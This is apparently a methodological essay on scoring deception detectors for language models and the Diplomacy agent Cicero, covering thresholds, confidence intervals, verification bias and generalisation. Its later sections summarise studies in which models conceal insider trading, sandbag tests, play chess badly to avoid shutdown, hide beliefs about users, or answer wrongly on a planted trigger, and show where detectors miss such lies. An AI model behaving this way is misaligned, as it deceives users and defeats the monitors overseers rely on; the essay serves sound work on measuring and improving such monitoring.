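The other detector was Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The researchers gave it the state of the board, the messages and the moves Cicero expected the sender to make, and asked whether the sender was being deceptive. It flagged 455 messages and was wrong about 412 of them. CTRL-D flagged 20 and was wrong about one, but it missed 61 lies. These counts are enough to calculate every score for a fixed set of flags:

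| | Prompted Llama | CTRL-D | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| False alarms | 412 | 1 | 0 |
| Lies missed | 37 | 61 | 80 |
| Recall | 54% | 24% | 0% |
| Precision | 9% | 95% | undefined |
| Accuracy | 0.551 | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.500 |
| F1 on lies | 0.161 | 0.380 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.427 | 0.674 | 0.479 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.05 | 0.46 | undefined |

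Recall is the only one of these scores on which Llama beats CTRL-D, and that lead means little. Llama flagged 455 messages, and reading that many at random would turn up about 36 lies, only seven fewer than Llama found. Reading CTRL-D's 20 flagged messages and then 435 of the others at random would turn up about 19 + 27 = 46 lies, more than Llama found. CTRL-D's 95% precision is much less certain than it looks because it rests on just 20 flags, but its lead over Llama's 9% is too large for that to matter.

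Wongkamjan and colleagues give Llama's recall as 0.551. With 43 lies flagged out of 80, it should be 0.538. No whole number of lies divided by 80 rounds to 0.551, but 43/78 does. The final version, published in July 2025, still gives a recall of 0.551 and a test set with 80 lies. Perhaps Llama gave no usable answer for two of the lies and the researchers left them out of the denominator. The results of a second prompt, which had Llama check each of Cicero's predicted moves against the conversation, also suggest a denominator below 80. The published precision (0.147), recall (0.065) and F1 (0.090) fit 5 correct flags out of 34 and a total of 77 lies.

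The first figure may instead be Llama's accuracy, copied into the recall column by mistake. Llama was right about 43 lies and 508 truthful messages, or 551 of 1,000, so its accuracy is exactly 0.551. The published F1 of 0.161 fits both 78 and 80 lies, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct. The error is too small to affect the comparison, but a published confusion matrix would have prevented it.

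The preprint describes the goal as maximising recall and concludes that CTRL-D's recall is low. The final version drops that goal and calls the recall good, although it is 0.238 in both. That is good enough for a warning that seldom appears and is nearly always right, which is how the researchers propose to use CTRL-D, but it would be poor for an audit meant to find most lies.

The researchers also ran the detectors on messages from Meta's collection of 40,000 Diplomacy games, where senders had not labelled their lies. Reviewers read the flagged messages and checked whether the sender's moves broke the proposal. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, with a precision of 72.7%. Llama with the second prompt flagged 6.6%, with a precision of 28.2%. With the first prompt, Llama flagged 41.3%, too many to check.

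Reading only the flagged messages can't give a method's recall, because the missed lies stay unread, but it does let us compare the recalls of two methods run on the same messages. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, and Llama flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282, so correct flags made up 1.0% of messages for CTRL-D and 1.9% for Llama. In these games, Llama caught nearly twice as many lies as CTRL-D, with about twelve times as many false alarms. On the labelled messages, the same Llama prompt had caught only five lies, while CTRL-D had caught 19. Wongkamjan and colleagues call CTRL-D the stronger method on both sets because of its precision, but precision alone doesn't show that the order of the recalls reversed.

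### What studies of language models' lies report

Some researchers who test detectors on language models' own lies do report recall at a fixed false positive rate. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, then measured recall separately in several scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately does badly on a test. The probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

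Measuring the false positive rate on ordinary chat makes sense, because that is most of what a monitor will read. The rate could be higher for honest answers in situations that encourage lying, so an evaluator should report the rate for those answers separately. The next table assumes a 1% false positive rate and 95% recall across 100,000 responses. The last column shows the precision if the probe caught only half of the lies.

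| Prevalence | Lies flagged | False alarms | Precision | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750 | 950 | 83% | 72% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 5% |

When lies are rare, the number of false alarms hardly changes with prevalence. At a 1% false positive rate, an operator with 100,000 responses a day would have to deal with about 1,000 false alarms daily, however rarely the model lied. By the earlier rule of thumb, if one response in 1,000 is a lie, the false positive rate has to fall to about 0.1% before half of the flags are right. Recall could be much lower at that threshold.

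*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tests several kinds of probe, mostly on the language model Mistral Small 3.1. It reports AUROC as its main measure, along with recall at a default threshold of 0.5, but doesn't give the false positive rate at that threshold. The paper says that real monitoring needs strict limits on false positives but leaves those to future work, because its aim is to measure how well a model's activations separate lies from truths. AUROC suits that aim, but the recall figures are harder to interpret without the false positive rate, since a probe that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

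The two published numbers do put a lower limit on the missing one. Beyond a threshold with recall r and false positive rate f, the ROC curve never drops below r, so the area under it is at least r × (1 − f). Therefore

f ≥ 1 − AUROC / r.

For the simplest probe, a logistic regression, this gives:

| Test set | Layer | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | deeper | 0.84 | 99% | at least 15% |
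| Harm-Pressure Choice | earlier | 0.64 | 96% | at least 33% |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | deeper | 0.31 | 76% | at least 59% |

In the Convincing Game, the model tries to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. If 5% of responses were lies, at most about a quarter of the flags would be right, even with a recall of 99%. In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose. The deeper probe's AUROC of 0.31 means it usually gave truthful answers more suspicious scores than lies. Its recall was still 76% because it flagged most answers, both truthful and false.

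### A threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose that a missed lie costs as much as m false alarms. Flagging a message that has a probability P of being a lie avoids an expected cost of P × m and adds an expected cost of 1 − P, so it is worthwhile if

P > 1 / (1 + m).

If a missed lie is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The default threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad. These thresholds require calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the messages a detector scores at 5% are lies. A detector trained on equal numbers of lies and truths will greatly overestimate the probability that an ordinary message is a lie.

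An evaluator without calibrated probabilities can count the errors at several thresholds and compare their weighted totals. The next table does this for 10,000 messages, 100 of them lies, and an invented detector. The detector's scores for lies and truths follow bell curves with means two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The last three columns show the weighted total, in units of one false alarm, for three values of m.

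| False positive rate | Lies flagged | False alarms | Precision | m = 5 | m = 20 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | undefined | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 58% | 440 | 1,730 | 8,610 |
| 1% | 37 | 99 | 27% | **414** | 1,359 | 6,399 |
| 5% | 64 | 495 | 11% | 675 | **1,215** | 4,095 |
| 10% | 76 | 990 | 7% | 1,110 | 1,470 | 3,390 |
| 20% | 88 | 1,980 | 4% | 2,040 | 2,220 | **3,180** |

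Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 27 more lies and adds 396 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra lie. That is worthwhile if m is 20 but not if m is 5. The best threshold also depends on prevalence. If only ten of the 10,000 messages were lies, the same change would catch about three more lies and add nearly 150 false alarms for each.

Anyone who picks the threshold that maximises accuracy or balanced accuracy is also choosing a value of m, usually without noticing. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so m is 1. Balanced accuracy gives all the lies together the same weight as all the truthful messages together, so at 1% prevalence one missed lie counts as much as 99 false alarms.

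The same costs can compare finished detectors. On Wongkamjan and colleagues' 1,000 messages, CTRL-D's errors cost 61m + 1 and those of Llama with the first prompt cost 37m + 412. Flagging every message would miss no lies and cost 920. CTRL-D has the lowest cost if m is below about 15, and flagging everything has the lowest cost above that. Llama is not the best choice at any value of m. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost over the whole range of costs and prevalences and would make it easy to see that a detector is never the best choice. They caution that readers need a good understanding of the two quantities on the axes.

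### A threshold from the time reviewers have

Costs are often hard to state, but evaluators usually know how many messages reviewers can read in a day. If reviewers can read 200 of 10,000, the simplest rule is to give them the 200 with the most suspicious scores. The invented detector would then catch 44 of the 100 lies, with a precision of 22%. Its false positive rate would be 1.6%, close to the 2% of messages that the reviewers read, because most of the flags are false alarms. The number of messages reviewers can read therefore largely determines the false positive rate, and the evaluator should report recall at that rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss similar measures for "early retrieval", where researchers can examine only the top-scoring cases.

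The value of m still matters when the number of flags is limited. With m at 5, the detector does best with roughly 140 flags or fewer, so reviewers who could read 200 should stop earlier. With m at 20, the best threshold in the table gives 559 flags, which is a reason to hire more reviewers if the current ones can read only 200. A fixed quota also sends reviewers 200 messages on days when nobody lied. If they always read the highest-ranked messages first, they may rarely see messages from groups of senders who seldom lie. McDermott and colleagues suggest ranking cases within each group when fairness requires every group to get a share of limited resources.

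Whichever rule evaluators use, they should choose the threshold on one set of messages and report results on another. If a test set has only a few dozen lies, the threshold that looks best on it will partly reflect luck, and the recall and precision measured at that threshold will tend to be too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their threshold on ordinary chat and measuring recall on other data.

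## Sampling messages and stating uncertainty

Another set of messages from the same source would give a detector a somewhat different recall, precision and false positive rate. The size of the difference depends on the count in each rate's denominator. Recall is the share of lies that the detector catches, so a test with 10,000 messages and 20 lies measures it no more precisely than a test with 40 messages and 20 lies. Truthful messages are plentiful when lies are rare, but showing that a false positive rate is very low takes thousands of them.

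### How many lies a test needs

Researchers usually state this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The table shows the interval for a detector that catches 80% of the lies in its test. It also shows how many randomly chosen messages an evaluator would have to label, on average, to find as many lies as the test contains.

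| Lies in the test | 95% interval for recall | Messages at 5% prevalence | Messages at 1% prevalence | Messages at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 4,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At 1% prevalence, 1,000 labelled messages contain only about ten lies, so the true recall could be anywhere from about half of lies to nearly all of them. Halving the width of that range takes roughly four times as many lies.

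### Intervals for small counts

The most common interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For an observed share s of n items, it is

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula fails on small tests of language models. If a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width. In simulated tests of 100 questions, the 95% intervals captured the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrapping, which resamples individual questions, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

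They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the true share that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, and its upper limit is the share that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. The interval captures the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval.

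CTRL-D, the Diplomacy detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues tested on 1,000 messages, shows how much the choice matters:

| | Count | Estimate | CLT | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 19 of 20 | 95% | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% |
| Recall | 19 of 80 | 24% | 14% to 33% | 16% to 34% | 15% to 35% |
| False positive rate | 1 of 920 | 0.11% | −0.10% to 0.32% | 0.02% to 0.61% | 0.003% to 0.60% |

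A checklist for authors, reprinted in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values such as negative error rates. The CLT interval for the false positive rate extends below 0%, and the one for precision reaches 105%. Cutting the intervals off at 0% and 100% would remove the impossible values, but the upper limit for the false positive rate would still be about half of what the other methods give.

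That upper limit matters for predicting precision. If 5% of messages are lies and recall stays at 24%, a false positive rate of 0.11% gives a precision of 92%, while a rate of 0.6% gives only about 67%. CTRL-D's precision of 73% on the second dataset is therefore consistent with the detector working equally well on both. Anyone using the CLT limit of 0.32% would have predicted a precision of at least 80% and might have concluded that the detector had got worse.

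The 73% is uncertain, and Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report how many flags their reviewers checked. The published figure, 0.727, could come from 8 lies in 11 flags, which has an exact interval of 39% to 94%, or from 800 in 1,100, which has an interval of about 70% to 75%.

### When a test finds no errors

If a detector raises no false alarms on n truthful messages, its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of f, the chance of seeing no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no false alarms in 920 truthful messages, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.33%. This is a one-sided limit; the upper end of a two-sided exact 95% interval is about 3.7/n.

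An evaluator needs about 3,000 truthful messages with no false alarms to show that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. A single false alarm raises the first number to about 4,700. Reference labels also have to be very reliable at these rates. If a "truthful" set of 3,000 messages contains three unnoticed lies and the detector flags them, its false positive rate will appear to be 0.1% even though it made no mistakes.

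The same rule applies to recall. A detector that catches all 30 lies in a test could still be missing 10% of lies.

### F1 scores and comparisons

The Wilson and exact formulas work only for shares of a fixed number of items, so they don't apply to F1. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each cell of the confusion matrix and draw thousands of sets of four probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those totals as its parameters. They calculate F1 for each draw and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For CTRL-D's F1 of 0.38, this gives an interval of about 0.27 to 0.50. The same draws can be used to calculate intervals for precision, the Matthews correlation or any other measure based on the four cells.

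Two detectors tested on the same messages should be compared using an interval for the difference between them, because separate intervals ignore which messages both got right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences, which is the typical size of the sampling error in the estimate. This standard error is smaller if the same items are hard for both systems. In the Diplomacy test games, recipients caught 32 lies that Peskov and colleagues' best model missed, and the model caught 28 that recipients missed. Recipients' recall was therefore 4/207, or 1.9 percentage points, higher. The interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +9 points, so we can't tell from these games which had the better recall. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalyses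 a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are also not statistically significant.

### Estimating recall when reviewers mostly read flags

Reviewers often check every flagged message but few unflagged ones, because most unflagged messages are truthful. The few they check can still give a rough estimate of recall.

Suppose that a detector flags 300 of 10,000 messages and reviewers find that 150 of those are lies. They then read a random sample of 200 from the 9,700 unflagged messages and find one lie. If one in 200 of all the unflagged messages is a lie, the detector missed about 9,700 / 200 = 48.5 lies, and

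recall = 150 / (150 + 48.5) = 76%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. An evaluator who used only the messages that reviewers had read would get a recall of 150/151, or 99%, and a false positive rate of 150/349, or 43%. The corrected false positive rate is about 1.5%. This error, called verification bias, arises because reviewers check flagged messages far more often than unflagged ones.

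The correction removes the bias but leaves a very wide interval. The exact interval for one lie in 200 runs from 0.013% to 2.75%, or from about one missed lie to 267 among the 9,700 messages. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 99%. One lie more or less in the sample also moves the estimate a long way:

| Lies found in 200 unflagged messages | Estimated lies missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
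|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 46% to 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 76% | 36% to 99% |
| 2 | 97 | 61% | 30% to 93% |
| 3 | 146 | 51% | 26% to 83% |

If reviewers read 2,000 unflagged messages and found ten lies, the estimate would still be 76%, but the interval would narrow to between 63% and 87%. The extra reading would hardly affect the false positive rate, which would be 1.6% instead of 1.5% even with 267 missed lies.

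Medical researchers have had the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity (recall) of 100% because doctors had found no cancers among the participants who tested negative. A single such case would have lowered the figure to 70%. In a study of 14,273 heart patients with 32 known false negatives, the corrected sensitivity was 65%, and changing the 32 to 25 or 40 would have moved it by only three points. The reliability of corrected recall therefore depends heavily on how many missed lies reviewers find.

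Begg and Greenes's method assumes that the choice of messages to check depends only on whether the detector flagged them. If reviewers also read unflagged messages because a recipient complained, those messages probably contain more lies than other unflagged messages, and the estimated recall will be too low. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision stays unbiased when selection depends on the test result alone, but not when it also depends on other information about the cases.

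Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had verification bias the researchers had not recognised.

### Reading more of the suspicious messages

Evaluators can use reviewers' time better if the detector gives each message a score. Suppose 700 of the 9,700 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold, and 5% of those are lies, compared with 0.15% of the other 9,000. The total is again about 48.5 missed lies. A random sample of 200 unflagged messages would include only about 14 of the 700.

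If reviewers instead read 100 messages from each group, they have to weight each message by one divided by its chance of selection. Each suspicious message then stands for seven messages, and each of the others stands for 90. If reviewers find five lies among the suspicious messages and none among the others, they would estimate 5 × 7 = 35 missed lies and a recall of 150/185, or 81%. Without the weights, they would apply the raw rate of 5/200 to all 9,700 messages and estimate 243 missed lies and a recall of 38%.

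Sampling more suspicious messages makes the estimate more precise, but only up to a point:

| Suspicious messages read | Other messages read | Standard error of the number of missed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (random sample) | 186 | 48 |
| 100 | 100 | 38 |
| 180 | 20 | 79 |

With only 20 messages sampled from the large group, each represents 450, so a single lie among them would add 450 to the estimated number of lies. The best split here is about 60 suspicious messages and 140 others, which gives a standard error of 35.

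An evaluator can't calculate a weight for messages that had no chance of selection, such as the unflagged messages in CTRL-D's second dataset. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) describes the same limit for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Only three of the projects are large enough to supply a sample of 40 tasks, so if an evaluator draws all 40 from a single project, no weighting can make the sample represent the other nine.

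### Messages from the same conversation

The intervals so far assume that messages are independent, but messages from one conversation share a sender, a recipient and often a topic. A detector that misreads one player's sarcasm may flag dozens of that player's truthful messages. An evaluator learns much less about how the detector performs on other players from fifty such mistakes than from one mistake on each of fifty players.

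Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of messages from each conversation. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the detector's results are within a conversation, from 0 (no more similar than between conversations) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which can replace n in the Wilson formula.

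For recall, m is the average number of lies per dialogue, and for the false positive rate it is the average number of truthful messages. The two Diplomacy test games contain up to 42 dialogues, with an average of about five lies and 54 truthful messages per dialogue. If ρ were 0.05 for both rates, the design effect would be 1.2 for recall and 3.65 for the false positive rate. The 207 lies would then provide as much information as about 173 independent lies, but the 2,268 truthful messages would provide only as much as about 620 independent ones.

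Miller instead calculates a clustered standard error from the results. He takes the ordinary squared standard error and, for every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster, adds the product of their deviations from the average score, divided by n². If items in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, as though the test had about a ninth as many questions. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

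A method that also works for precision and F1 is to resample whole conversations:

1. Draw conversations at random, putting each back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Combine all the messages from the drawn conversations into one confusion matrix, counting a conversation twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Calculate recall, precision and any other measures from that matrix.
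4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the values for each measure.

Suppose a detector catches 19 of 80 lies, which come from ten conversations with eight lies each. If it caught every lie in two conversations, three lies in a third and none in the other seven, resampling the conversations gives an interval for recall of 0% to 50%. The Wilson interval, which treats the lies as independent, is 16% to 34%.

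CTRL-D's 1,000 test messages may have this problem. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that they sampled them from the rest of the twelve games without further selection. A random sample of single messages from those games would contain about 50 lies, give or take seven, so the 80 in CTRL-D's sample would be extremely unlikely. Lies made up 8.4% of messages in the two test games, so the sample may have come mostly from those two. If so, CTRL-D's intervals are probably too narrow.

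Resampling dialogues doesn't completely solve this, because each player takes part in up to six dialogues and may lie in a similar way in all of them. Resampling whole games would account for this similarity, but with two games there are only three possible combinations (the first game twice, the second twice, or one of each).

Qiu found that this method does badly with few clusters. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates, intervals from resampling ten templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With two software projects from SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 53%, and with one it was zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors made intervals too narrow on small tests. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was reliable.

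An evaluator who can still choose the messages should therefore take only a few from each of many conversations and games. Qiu found that 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. Reviewers can still read the surrounding conversation before labeling a single sampled message.

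If the messages come from only a few games, earlier data can help estimate the uncertainty. Qiu estimated ρ from other questions or from earlier models' results and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time, even for tests with very few sources. For Diplomacy, an evaluator could use the nine training games to estimate how much recipients' recall varies from game to game. But Qiu's correction worked well only for simple averages. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, the intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time. Precision and F1 aren't simple averages either, so an evaluator should check the correction on earlier games before relying on it for those measures.

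## Carrying a test result over to real traffic

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a detector's recall and false positive rate, but only for messages like the ones in the test. Test sets usually contain a much higher share of lies than real traffic, and their lies and truthful messages may also differ in kind. An evaluator can correct for the share of lies with arithmetic but needs new measurements to correct for differences in kind. Researchers disagree about whether they have any reliable examples of the lies that worry AI developers most.

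### Reweighting a test matrix

Suppose a detector catches 450 of the 500 lies in a test and flags 25 of the 500 truthful messages. Its precision is 450/475, or 95%. An operator expects 200 lies in 10,000 real messages, a prevalence of 2%. Each test lie then stands for 200/500 = 0.4 real lies, and each truthful test message stands for 9,800/500 = 19.6 real ones. Multiplying each row of the test matrix by its weight gives the matrix to expect:

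| | Flagged in test | Not flagged in test | Weight | Flagged in traffic | Not flagged in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 450 | 50 | 0.4 | 180 | 20 |
| Truthful messages | 25 | 475 | 19.6 | 490 | 9,310 |

The detector would make 180 correct flags and 490 incorrect ones, so its precision would be 27%. The precision formula gives the same result, but the reweighted matrix also gives every other measure. F1 on lies, for example, falls from 0.92 to 0.41, while accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.9%.

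The weights also magnify chance errors, since each false alarm in the test counts as nearly 20 in the traffic. With 25 false alarms in 500 truthful messages, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 3.4% to 7.3%. Even if recall were exactly 90%, precision could be from 20% to 35%. A test with 250 false alarms in 5,000 truthful messages would narrow that range to between 25% and 29%.

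Reweighting assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed while prevalence changes. This is true if real lies are as easy for the detector to catch as the test lies, and real truthful messages are as easy for it to leave unflagged as the truthful test messages. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the same detector could perform if that assumption is wrong.

| What differs in the traffic | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
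|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prevalence | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Three quarters of lies are of a kind with 30% recall | 90 | 490 | 16% |
| A tenth of truthful messages resemble lies, and the detector flags 30% of them | 180 | 735 | 20% |
| Both of the above | 90 | 735 | 11% |
| Truthful messages are easier, with a 1% false positive rate | 180 | 98 | 65% |

The last row is also realistic, because researchers often collect truthful messages from scenarios designed to provoke lies, and everyday messages may look much less suspicious.

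### Spectrum effects in medicine

Medical researchers have known about this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how well a test works. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases come in degrees, and tests make most of their mistakes on people near the line between ill and well, so a study that compares clearly ill people with clearly healthy ones misses most of those mistakes.

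Suppose a family doctor wants to test patients with coughs and colds for bacterial infection. One study of the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A second study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, and the doctor adjusts correctly for that prevalence, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's.

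*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* links specificity to the other conditions present in patients without the disease, and sensitivity to how severe the disease is in patients who have it. Similarly, a lie detector's specificity depends on how many truthful messages resemble lies, and its sensitivity depends on how many lies are hard to notice, such as slight exaggerations.

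Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a link between prevalence and at least one of the two rates. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point that prevalence rose. Evaluators shouldn't rely on this pattern to predict fewer false alarms where lies are rare if their test had equal numbers of lies and truths. The test's designers chose that prevalence, so it doesn't indicate how difficult the messages are.

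Precision can also stay the same when both rates change. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, point out that differences between groups distort the probability of disease after a test only if they change the likelihood ratios. If the detector's recall fell from 90% to 72% and its false positive rate from 5% to 4%, its likelihood ratio would still be 18 and its precision 27%, but it would catch 36 fewer of the 200 lies.

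### Kinds of lie the detector has not seen

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how well detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of language models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model denied facts that it had stated when asked neutrally. In others, it deliberately played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, or agreed with a user's mistake. The researchers then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training them on half of the lie types and using test data with equal numbers of lies and truths.

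AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types in the training data. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without the extra training. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Training on one false claim of inability did help with another, which suggests the detectors had learned what a particular kind of scenario looks like.

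The practical difference is larger than those AUROC values suggest. If scores for lies and truths follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would perform as follows:

| | AUROC 0.95 | AUROC 0.70 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 6% to 8% |
| Precision with 50% lies | 98% | 85% to 89% |
| Precision with 2% lies | 51% | 10% to 15% |

On a balanced test, both detectors would seem to raise mostly correct flags. In traffic with 2% lies, about half of one detector's flags would be correct, compared with at most 15% of the other's.

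Hopkins and colleagues found that a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. This is the study's most encouraging result, but some scenarios included an explicit instruction to lie, which makes a lie easy to spot for anyone who can read the whole transcript.

Earlier evidence pointed the same way. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models in seven settings. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two of these settings. In one, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive the user about whether a simple statement is true. In the other, researchers fine-tuned the models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting. The Convincing Game and Harm-Pressure Choice, described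 earlier, also come from Liars' Bench. In another setting, a model acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having such a belief.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that two families of detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many Liars' Bench settings. One family uses probes on a model's activations. The other asks the model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers.

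Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, then ran their own tests. They prompted 31 models to lie about trivia, and separately fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. They included a probe of their own, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". The table gives the median results for the fine-tuned models and for prompted lies on the models they were built from:

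| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the fine-tuned models' reasoning, scored 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning.

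When a prompt instead of fine-tuning made a model hide the user's gender, the standard probe and the unrelated questions still performed near chance, but the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. So the standard probe and the unrelated questions seem to fail on this kind of lie however it arises, while the "did you lie?" probe seems to fail because of the fine-tuning.

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means that recall is only four percentage points above the false positive rate. Recall could be 5% with a false positive rate of 1%, or 50% with a false positive rate of 46%. At 2% prevalence, precision would be 9% in the first case and 2% in the second, and the operator would get about 46 times as many false alarms in the second.

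### A threshold set on the wrong unit

Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for these three detectors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used the same approach for the probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. When Cooney and colleagues repeated that work, they found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled across ordinary replies, but the probe scores a whole reply by averaging over its tokens. With a threshold set from whole-reply scores, recall in a roleplaying scenario fell from 96% to 73.2%.

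The correction lowered recall, so it must have raised the threshold. The original threshold therefore flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. If the false positive rate really is 1% and 2% of replies are lies, the lower recall reduces precision from 66% to 60%. The share of lies the probe misses rises from 4% to 27%.

### Labels made by another rule

A detector's error rates also depend on the rule that produced the labels. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled answers automatically. In the sycophancy settings, for example, they counted an answer as a lie if it moved towards the user's opinion. Some of those changes were probably random, because models also moved away from the user's opinion. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-5 review the labels with access to the correct answers and other background information. This review changed about a quarter of the labels, and 46% of those in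 the "self-sycophancy" setting, which tests whether a model judges a message differently when told that it wrote the message itself.

The new labels are probably better, but the evidence for them is limited. One person checked ten examples or fewer of each kind. GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten sycophancy examples and on six of the ten from games. The exact 95% interval for the agreement rate on games runs from 26% to 88%.

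GPT-5 also applied a broader definition of lying than the one the researchers give at the start, which requires a model to say something false while knowing it is false. Their instructions told GPT-5 not to infer intent and to count exaggeration, evasion and misleading but technically true statements as lies. If an operator estimates prevalence by the narrower definition but takes recall from labels based on the broader one, the resulting precision does not apply to either definition.

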